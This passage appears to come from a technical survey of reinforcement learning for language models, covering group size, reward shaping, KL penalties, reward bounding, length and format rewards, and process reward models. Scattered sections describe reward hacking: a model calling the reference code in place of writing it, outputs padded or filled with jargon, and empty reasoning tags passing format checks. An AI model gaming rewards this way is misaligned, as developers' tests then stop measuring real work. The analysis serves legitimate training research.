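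Signal starvation is the problem of groups in which every attempt gets the same score. If attempts are independent, all $n$ succeed with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. What remains is the chance of a mixed group, the quantity that *Knapsack RL* also calculates and that CANOPY's researchers call signal coverage:

$$P_{\text{sig}}(p,n)=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

At a success rate of 5%, going from 8 attempts to 32 raises coverage from 34% to 81%. When $p$ is small, $p^n$ is negligible, and solving for $n$ gives the group size needed for a target coverage $\tau$:

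$$n\gtrsim\frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A task with a 5% success rate needs about 32 attempts to reach 80% coverage. A task with a 1% success rate needs about 160, and one with a 0.1% success rate needs about 1,600.

When a small group produces a signal on a hard task, it usually comes from a single success. In a group of $n$, that success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$ and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. The researchers think this explains why earlier work, with groups of eight or fewer, found the hardest tasks harmful and dropped them. CANOPY keeps those tasks, estimates their success rate in a pilot run, and uses the estimate to set the group size.

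### Policy drift

Few tasks in interactive environments have reliable checks, so training has to repeat the same ones. The policy can then settle into a narrow set of behaviours and stop exploring. The researchers attribute this to four practices: training without a KL penalty, using one batch for several updates, averaging the loss within each attempt (which gives tokens in long attempts less weight), and rewarding partial success, which may lead the policy to optimise a proxy.

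CANOPY reverses each of them. It adds a small KL penalty that pulls the policy towards the original model. It makes one update per batch and then samples again. It averages the loss over all the tokens the policy wrote, leaving out the environment's replies. It gives a reward of 1 to an attempt that passes every test and 0 to any other.

The researchers also limit the whole attempt during training, but not the length of individual turns. At test time they raise the overall limits from 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens to 100 turns and 61,000 tokens.

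### What CANOPY achieved

AppWorld is a simulated environment in which an agent writes and runs Python to operate everyday applications, and unit tests check the resulting state. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on 90 AppWorld tasks, with 32 attempts per task in each update. Under the limits used in training, the trained model's average success rate on the 168 standard test tasks was 79.5%, up from 22.8% for the original model. It rose to 83.2% under the larger test-time limits.

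A single run submitted in February 2026 topped the public leaderboard with 86.9% on the standard set, and scored 67.6% on a harder set that includes applications absent from training. The next-best trained model was nearly 12 points behind on the standard set, although higher scores have been reported for two systems built around much larger closed models.

The 86.9% also exceeds the 58.9% of tasks that the original model solved at least once in four tries. The researchers take this as evidence that training added abilities rather than making existing ones more reliable. But four tries is a weak test of what a model can do, because a model that solves a task 5% of the time would usually fail all four.

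The software repair run trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts per task and excluded every repository that appears in the test set, SWE-bench Verified. The model's average success rate on that test set rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. Attempts that produced no usable patch scored −0.2 and wrong patches scored 0, so the reward wasn't quite outcome-only in the AppWorld sense, and a group with no success could still produce a gradient. If half the attempts in such a group produced wrong patches and half produced no usable patch, dividing by the standard deviation would give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group where half the attempts succeed. The result supports training without step scores, but it is weaker evidence that a bare pass/fail reward is enough.

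### Which choices mattered

The researchers retrained the AppWorld model six times, changing one element of the recipe each time.

| Change to CANOPY | Effect on the 79.5% score, in points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch, each on half of it | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No KL penalty | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | −1.8 |

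Each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers estimate the evaluation's standard error at about half a point, but this estimate doesn't include the variation between training runs.

The group-size result is less conclusive than it looks because the run with groups of 8 made the same number of updates as the run with groups of 32, so it trained on only a quarter as many attempts. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, each attempt's expected contribution to the gradient would be proportional to $(n-1)/n$, or 0.875 for groups of 8 and 0.969 for groups of 32. Four groups of 8 would then contribute nearly as much on average as one group of 32. CANOPY also divides by the standard deviation, which complicates this estimate. The researchers call a comparison with equal numbers of attempts the most important open check on their central claim.

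Splitting each batch doubled the number of updates and halved the data behind each, so the 17.4-point drop in score can't all be attributed to stale attempts. The policy also became much less varied, with its entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are) ending at 0.036, against 0.217 in the main run. Removing the KL penalty lowered entropy almost as much, to 0.038, but the score fell less than half as far.

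The researchers treat the 1.8-point disadvantage of partial credit as suggestive. They infer only that partial credit isn't necessary when exploration is adequate, not that it does harm. The test also gave partial credit little opportunity to help, because its main advantage is distinguishing between failed attempts, and in the main run all-fail groups disappeared within about ten updates. No run combined partial credit with groups of eight, where it might have made up for the missing successes.

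### The price of large groups

The main AppWorld run used 259,200 attempts, or 2,880 for each of its 90 training tasks. It processed about 3.5 billion tokens and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, roughly 2,690 GPU-hours. A company can afford a run like this, which produces one specialist model, but most university groups would find it expensive.

The AppWorld attempts averaged 42.5 turns but only about 11,000 response tokens. The software-repair run capped responses at about 37,000 tokens, and the SWE-bench set-up in Zhang's survey averaged 131,000. At that length, 259,200 attempts would use about 34 billion tokens, ten times the AppWorld total, and some tasks would also need hours of real time per attempt. CANOPY therefore counters the claim that outcome rewards fail over dozens of turns, but it doesn't show that large groups remain practical when each attempt is ten times longer. The researchers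 also limit their claim to tasks where code can check the result.

Outcome-only training also depends heavily on correct scoring, since the final score is its only signal. If the server crashes during a good attempt and it scores 0, GRPO makes every token in that attempt less likely. CANOPY drops such attempts before computing the group's mean. Similar runs had stalled near 47% on an unreliable server, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% once it was stable. This difference is larger than any in the table, though the researchers can't separate the effect of false failures from that of lost attempts.

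### When no attempt succeeds

If the success rate is zero, signal coverage is zero for every group size. The two CANOPY models started with success rates of 22.8% and 31.3% on their test tasks.

DeepSeek's early runs used weaker models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and produced no meaningful gains on AIME. It saw substantial improvement only after moving to 32 billion and above. But a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally tuned version, so size isn't the whole explanation. The gains seem to depend on whether the model sometimes succeeds before training begins.

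When the final outcome gives a model too little to learn from, it needs another source of information. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench as "stable but not learning" and reports turning to distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one. In DeepSeek's results, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while one of the same size trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

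A more awkward case is when all honest attempts fail but a dishonest one passes. In *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast GPU programs, a 7-billion-parameter model often skipped writing the program and called the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. These attempts were probably the only ones to earn a reward, and group normalisation then amplified them.

Larger groups don't solve this problem, and they can give the policy more chances to learn an exploit. If an exploit appears in 1% of attempts and nothing else succeeds, about 8% of groups of 8 and 28% of groups of 32 will contain it. A lone exploit in a group of 32 gets an advantage of about +5.6.

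The same weakness affects mathematics and science questions with short answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, without claiming to have shown causation, that rewarding final answers encourages models to guess and then verify. A guess that might be right always has a higher expected reward than giving up, and a lucky answer earns the same reward as a derived one. In such cases, the single score misleads training as well as slowing it, and training on more samples only reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

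*Kevin* switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but that model still left the hardest operations to the existing library and rewrote only the easy ones. The paper then changed the scoring to give 0 to any answer that used the library's functional operators.

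## The view that the score should be reshaped before use

The case for reshaping is that a raw score is a faulty measurement, so developers should correct its known faults before training on it. Some corrections, such as *Kevin*'s fix, change what counts as success. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of addition to a reward that never does this, and their theorem helps to separate corrections that only assist learning from those that set a new goal.

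### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

The addition is the change in the potential $\Phi(s)$ from one state to the next. For a half-written proof, the potential might be an estimate of how close the proof is to completion. At each step, the policy receives

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Now add up these terms from step $t$ to the final state $s_T$, with the usual discounting:

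$$\sum_{l=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,l-t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{l+1})-\Phi(s_l)\big]=\gamma^{\,T-t}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_t)$$

Every intermediate potential appears twice, with a plus sign when the attempt reaches the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaped return is

$$G'_t=G_t-\Phi(s_t)$$

The state $s_t$ is fixed before the model chooses its next token, so the same potential is subtracted whichever token it picks, and the best choice doesn't change. The potential is therefore a baseline and, by the earlier proof, subtracting it can reduce noise but can't change the expected gradient.

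The invented example from the discussion of PPO shows the cancellation. Its critic predicted a chance of success of 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.2, and the attempt failed. With those predictions as potentials, a final potential of 0 and $\gamma=1$, the three shaping terms are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2, which add up to −0.5. A successful attempt with potentials of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 gets shaping terms of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.9, which also add up to −0.5. It then gets a reward of 1, so its total is still 1 higher than the failed attempt's.

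Potential-based shaping has no effect in standard GRPO. It changes the total score of every attempt at a task by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group mean removes that change. The shaping can only help an algorithm that computes a separate return from each step.

PPO's critic can learn to cancel the effect of shaping based on a potential $\Phi$. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on recovering the prompts behind generated images, states that once the critic's predictions fall by $\Phi$, every estimated advantage is the same as without shaping. Until the critic has adjusted, shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to its predictions, so a good potential gives an untrained critic a better starting point.

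The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Suppose attempts score 0 or 1 equally often. With a potential of 0.5, the multipliers on the gradient are −0.5 and +0.5, with a mean square of 0.25. With a potential of −10, they are 10 and 11, with a mean square of 110.5, so the updates are far noisier although their average is unchanged. The paper proposes taking potentials from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its pilot ran without the shaping, so it provides no evidence on whether those potentials speed up training.

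Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any shaping term without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. It may leave the best policy unchanged in other environments, but the developer has no guarantee of this.

### Published methods and the conditions

The cancellation requires the potential to depend only on the current state, so the potential can't use information about how the attempt turns out. The potential must be zero at the end of the attempt, and the shaping term must use the same discount as the return. The potential must also be held fixed during each policy update, or the policy could earn reward by changing it.

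Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train a potential for simulated robot tasks by asking a small vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal. Wrong answers should slow learning without changing the task. They meet the end-of-episode condition by setting the potential to zero there, and they cap it at 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the total reward for that step is at least 0.1 after the previous state's potential is subtracted.

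Müller and Kudenko keep retraining the potential, and cite a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds when they do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical guarantee as covering only fixed potentials. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises freezing the potential before training the policy. For policy gradients, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the terms still cancel if a developer changes the potential only between batches and uses one version throughout each attempt. Problems arise when stored rewards or a critic reflect an older version. Müller and Kudenko recompute their stored rewards after each change.

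Some language-model papers don't claim the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) used language models to design rewards and states that these rewards aren't potential-based. It warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts. If each valid tool call earned 0.05, an agent could collect 2 points from 40 needless calls, twice the reward of 1 for finishing the task. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the theorem and trains a shaping function whose output is added to a reward model's score. The guarantee covers the combined reward only if the function keeps the potential form.

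Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, do claim it. They trained a reward model to compare reasoning on 103,000 pairs of traces, all with correct answers, so that it would judge the quality of the reasoning separately from the answer. During reinforcement learning they combined its score $r_t$ with a correctness score $r_v$ of 0 or 1:

$$r=r_v\,\big(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\big),\qquad \alpha=0.2$$

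Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

The proof sets the potential of each partial response to its thinking score if the final answer turns out to be correct, and to zero otherwise. This potential depends on the outcome, which the partial text doesn't determine. It is also zero at the prompt instead of at the end, so the shaping terms cancel to leave the thinking score of the finished response, which is an ordinary bonus on the whole attempt. If the potential were zero at the end, there would be no bonus.

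The new reward does change which policies are best. Suppose two policies always answer correctly, with sigmoid thinking scores of 0.5 and 0.9. On correctness alone they tie at 1, but the new reward gives them 0.90 and 0.98. Every correct response still outscores every wrong one, so a policy that could choose any response would choose a correct one. But a real model may have to trade accuracy for better thinking scores, and the new reward can favour the less accurate policy. Being right 85% of the time with perfect thinking scores earns 0.85, while being right every time with the worst scores earns 0.80.

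Compared with training on correctness alone, adding the bonus raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.8 points across three models, and on five science and general reasoning benchmarks by 2.1 to 3.9. A true potential-based term couldn't have produced these gains, because GRPO's group mean would have cancelled it. More likely, the bonus helped by distinguishing one correct attempt from another. This sets a slightly different goal for training, which seems to have been a better one here.

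### The KL penalty and over-optimisation

Early RLHF changed the goal deliberately. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and its predecessors trained on a reward model's score minus the KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In practice the algorithm charges the penalty token by token. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, give the reward for each token before the last as

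$$r_t=-\eta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The last token also gets the reward model's score. A token's reward falls by $0.69\eta$ when the policy assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and rises by the same amount when the policy assigns it half. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the total penalty is $\eta$ times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

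These terms telescope too. The potential is $-\eta$ times the log-ratio for all the text so far, but it depends on the policy and isn't zero at the end, so the penalty changes the goal. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The penalty makes the policy keep some of each response's original probability, and one extra point of score then makes a response $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely relative to the others. That factor is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

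Developers needed the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score fitted the curve

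$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Beyond the peak, the training score misleads the policy, and more samples only take it further in the wrong direction. In their runs the KL penalty didn't raise the large model's score at any given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

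Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, which shows that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. A policy can then get a huge average score from a few absurd responses while staying close to its starting point overall, unless the score itself is limited.

### Centring, clipping and bounding

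Centring subtracts the score of a reference response, usually one that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. This score is a baseline that doesn't change the objective, because it doesn't depend on the policy's response. Dividing by a standard deviation or a range keeps scores in the same order but changes their size relative to the KL penalty. Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, so the policy gains no extra reward by scoring above it.

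Preference as Reward, or PAR, which Fu and colleagues propose, combines centring with a smooth limit. It compares the score $r$ of the policy's response with the scores of $M$ reference responses:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, assuming that the probability of a judge preferring one response to the other is the sigmoid of the difference in their scores. PAR's reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to the reference. It is 0.5 when the two have the same score.

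The effect on a raw score of 2 and one of 8 depends on the reference.

| | Raw score 2 | Raw score 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sigmoid | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| After it, reference score 0 | 0.881 | 0.9997 | 0.119 |
| After it, reference score 5 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.905 |

With a reference of 0, both responses score well above the reference, and the second response's extra 6 points add little to its reward. Going from 2 to 3 adds 0.072 to the reward, but going from 8 to 9 adds only 0.0002. With a reference of 5, one response scores below the reference and the other above it, so the sigmoid gives them very different rewards.

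The sigmoid never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt when there is one reference. An exploit with the highest raw score still gets the highest shaped score, but the policy has less to gain from pursuing it. The sigmoid can, however, favour a steady policy over a riskier one with a higher raw average. With a reference of 0, suppose one policy always scores 2, while another scores 8 half the time and −2 the other half. The second policy has the higher raw average, 3 against 2, but the first has the higher shaped average, 0.88 against 0.56. On pass/fail rewards the sigmoid would do almost nothing, because any function of a score with only two values just shifts and rescales it.

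### PAR's design rules and results

Fu and colleagues derive PAR from two rules. The first is that the reward should be bounded. PPO's critic minimises a squared error, so an error of 8 counts 64 times as much as an error of 1, and a few extreme scores can dominate its training. They support the rule with a theorem that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but at their setting of $\gamma=0.999$ this limit is one million, which rules out very little. The variance of a final score between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, which is a simpler and more useful limit.

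The second rule is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. Training starts from the reference model, so centred scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The slope flattens as scores climb to levels where the reward model is less reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probability tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, a lead of only 1.4 raw points, and tracked them less well above that.

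The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples from a preference dataset. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions, and the results were adjusted for length.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate against the starting model | Answer length, as a multiple of the starting model's |
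|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Rescale to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

A win rate of 0.1% means that training destroyed the model. Fu and colleagues describe one policy, trained on the unshaped reward, that answered a request for aerospace slides with strings of technical jargon. Another was asked to compare the cost of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it described Caribbean holidays at length and gave no comparison.

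The table supports the first rule better than the second. Rescaling to 0–1 never levels off, yet it came within four points of PAR. Clipping around a running mean probably failed because the limits rise with the scores, so the policy can keep raising its score. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce reward hacking in a separate test. The logarithm of a sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound, so very low scores can still reach the critic.

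Comparisons between curves support the second rule. Centred sigmoids beat uncentred ones, and a sigmoid shifted to rise late led to slow learning and then reward hacking. PAR also stayed effective for longer than its closest rivals. During a second pass through the training data, its win rate held up while that of the 0–1 rescaling declined. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten.

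The comparison probably overstates PAR's advantage. The unshaped run used a KL coefficient of 0.005. In another test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate, so a stronger penalty might have prevented some of the collapse. They also scored every method at the end of one pass instead of at its best point. They acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint and mainly makes the choice of when to stop training less critical.

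On a second dialogue dataset, the researchers compared PAR only with unshaped training, using four models, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate fell to zero without shaping, while training with PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B never collapsed, and PAR made little difference. Two of the researchers also judged 200 responses from the PAR run on the small Gemma model. They preferred the trained policy 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%, although neither was independent.

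The benefit was smaller with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the final win rate was about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 without it, but on Qwen3-4B it was slightly lower with PAR, at 0.81, than without it, at 0.84. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic, which GRPO lacks. Group normalisation may also undo part of the shaping. In a group of two attempts with raw scores of 2 and 8, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 with or without the sigmoid.

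Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, reached about 0.74 on Llama and beat both versions of GRPO there. These tests support bounding a learned reward model's score, especially with PPO, but they all used dialogue, so they don't show whether bounding helps on reasoning tasks.

### Length penalties

Length can become part of the goal because a reward model scores longer answers higher or because a developer wants to limit spending. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that longer responses accounted for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF, and in their own runs the failed policies produced the longest answers. Reasoning models pose a different problem, because extra tokens may improve the answer but always cost money.

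DAPO, the GRPO variant introduced earlier, penalises only answers close to the length limit. Let $L_{\max}$ be the limit and $L_{\mathrm{cache}}$ the width of a margin before it. An answer of $|y|$ tokens receives

$$R_{\mathrm{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\mathrm{cache}}\\[4pt]\dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\mathrm{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\mathrm{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\mathrm{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt]-1, & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

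DAPO adds a length penalty to a correctness reward of +1 or −1. In its published run, the limit was 20,480 tokens and the penalty began 4,096 tokens earlier, at 16,384. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, which leaves +0.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. The penalty grows gradually, so a sound solution that runs slightly over 16,384 tokens loses little reward.

A correct answer at the limit still scores 0, well above a short wrong one, so the penalty doesn't favour brevity over correctness when the result is certain, but it can when the result is uncertain. Suppose a policy has a guess ready when it enters the margin. Using the whole margin loses 1 point, while turning a wrong answer into a correct one gains 2. Continuing to the limit therefore raises the expected score only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, so the policy can learn to guess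 and stop when it nears the limit.

The penalty also creates a signal in groups where every attempt is wrong. If some attempts enter the margin, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO makes the shorter failures more likely. Group normalisation can magnify even a small difference in reward.

A simpler penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from every answer, on easy and hard problems alike. If a correct answer scores 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, dropping 2,000 tokens of checking raises the reward by 0.2, as much as a 20-point rise in the chance of success. A policy will therefore drop a check of that length if it adds less than 20 points to the chance of success.

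*Length Value Model* proposes a discounted version. Each token costs $1-\gamma$, and later costs count for less, so an answer with $n$ tokens still to come has a return of

$$G=-(1-\gamma^{\,n})$$

This number lies between −1 and 0. With $\gamma=0.999$, it is −0.10 when 100 tokens remain and −0.63 when 1,000 remain. A separate network learns from the lengths of sampled answers to predict it after each token, so the method needs no human labels.

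One of the paper's two uses for these predictions in reinforcement learning is to add the per-token penalties to the task reward. This changes the goal, and because the total penalty levels off, it penalises extra tokens more in short answers than in long ones. The total rises by 0.63 between 0 and 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.01 between 4,000 and 5,000. Training could therefore make short answers even shorter while doing little to shorten the longest ones.

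Using the predictions as a potential leaves the goal unchanged. The shaping term rewards a token when the network predicts that the answer will end sooner after it. Setting the potential to zero at the end makes these rewards cancel. If the predictions were used as a baseline for correctness, they would reduce noise only to the extent that the remaining length predicts success. The paper ran no reinforcement learning, so neither use has results yet. Its experiments tested how well the network predicts and controls the length of answers from models that had already finished training.

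The paper reports a loss of accuracy that may come from training with a length penalty. It tested ART, a published 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that its developers had trained with such a penalty, on AIME 2025. ART's answers averaged 5,599 tokens, 15% fewer than the 6,595 of the model it started from, and its accuracy was 51.25%, almost nine points below that model's 60.00%. Steering the original model to about the same length gave an accuracy of 54.17%. The comparison covers only one model and one small benchmark, and it includes no version trained in the same way without the penalty, so it can't show that the penalty alone caused the loss.

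### Format rewards

A developer may need an answer inside specific tags, or a tool call that a program can read. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that a regular expression, a simple text-matching rule, can check this. The check takes little compute and gives a training signal even before the model solves any problems. Like CANOPY's penalty for unusable patches, it can give different scores to attempts in a group where every attempt fails.

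A simple pattern check tests only what the pattern specifies. If it requires a pair of reasoning tags but doesn't examine the text between them, a policy can earn the reward even when that text is empty or meaningless.

Multiplying the format and correctness rewards, instead of adding them, stops a well-formatted wrong answer from scoring the same as a badly formatted correct one. It also removes the early signal that made the format reward useful, because only a correct answer in the right format earns any reward. The choice between adding and multiplying also arises with any penalty for a visible feature, including penalties from monitors that read a model's reasoning.

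Format rewards usually matter most at the start of training. Once every attempt in a group follows the format, an added format reward is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

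## The view that each step should be scored

While a format reward checks only the shape of an answer, a process reward applies to the reasoning itself.

The main argument for process rewards is that they carry more information than outcome rewards. In a 15-step solution, the first mistake can occur at any step, or there may be none, so a label marking its position provides up to $\log_2 16=4$ bits, compared with at most one for a pass or fail. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) add in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a failing grade is least informative on hard problems, because most attempts at them contain an error. Step scores can also reward sound work in a failed attempt and penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

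*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) also makes a safety argument. If developers reward an assistant for users' reported satisfaction, it can get more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, a later change in the users' preferences can't raise the reward for that action. This protection requires ratings that don't depend on outcomes, so many newer step scorers lack it because they learn from final results.

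### Human labels

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K's school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in the model's solution, with a reference solution beside it. The researchers used the resulting 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to train a process reward model (PRM), which predicts whether all the steps so far are correct. They also trained an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right.

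The process reward model (PRM) and the outcome reward model (ORM) were first used to choose among finished answers. The language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a vote weighted by the scores selected one answer. The selected answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM.

They then used the scorers in training, through expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best outputs. The ORM picked the best of 96 complete solutions. The PRM picked the best of 96 candidates for each step, and the model continued from the chosen step. All the models below started from the same model, which had been fine-tuned on worked solutions.

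| Further training | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, chosen from 96 | Flawed reasoning among the chosen correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final-answer check | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ORM | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| PRM | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The PRM gave no advantage over the ORM in training, and did worse when the model wrote only one answer. The ORM had partly learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM found it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

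Scoring the reasoning helped more when the model had never seen worked solutions beyond the five in its prompt. After training on final answers alone, 12.4% of the correct answers it chose contained flawed reasoning, compared with 5.5% after training with the ORM. One correct answer about face masks relied on the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". These error rates are noisy because the annotators often disagreed.

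Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. They showed annotators wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, since each contained a mistake that the PRM had missed.

A PRM of this kind learns to output a probability $r_k$ that step $k$ is correct. With human labels $y_k$ of 1 or 0, training minimises

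$$-\sum_k\big[y_k\log r_k+(1-y_k)\log(1-r_k)\big]$$

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities to estimate the chance that every step was correct. Their best process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, with as many as 1,860 solutions to choose from per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it chose correctly for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

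The two large scorers had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large PRM to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Models trained on the step labels did better at every dataset size. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of label because their study had too few step labels.

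All of these results come from using the scorer to choose among solutions. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions only to lay them out step by step, not to raise their scores, so the scorer was only applied to solutions the model would have written anyway. Training a model to raise the score shifts it towards whatever scores higher, which could include kinds of solution that the scorer has not encountered.

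### True but useless steps

If a problem gives a train's speed and journey time and asks for the distance, the step "The train travels at 60 kilometres an hour" is correct but only repeats the question. A scorer for correctness might give it 0.99, and a policy rewarded with the sum of its step scores could get 9.9 by writing ten such sentences.

When collecting labels, Lightman and colleagues called a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive if it also moved towards the solution. At first, they built solutions one step at a time, continuing from a neutral step when no positive one was available. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. The team then switched to labelling complete solutions. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, has a similar category for correct steps that are redundant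 or add little.

Useless steps are mostly harmless when step scores are used to choose among finished answers, because a solution with some padding can still be right. The best scoring rule that Lightman and colleagues tested counted neutral steps as correct. In training, however, the policy can learn to write more of whatever earns reward, including useless steps if they are rewarded.

A step can make progress without being correct. A wrong guess may lead the policy to check its work and find a better method. A correctness score penalises that guess, while a progress score measures whether it made success more likely.

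### The success rate of continuations

Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by researchers at Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere, replaces them with sampling. A second model, the completer, continues a partial solution $N$ times from the end of step $k$, and a program compares the answers $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share that match:

$$y_k^{\mathrm{soft}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a^*]$$

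The hard label is 1 if any continuation matches and 0 otherwise. The PRM then learns to predict these labels from the text, so it needs no continuations when it scores new attempts.

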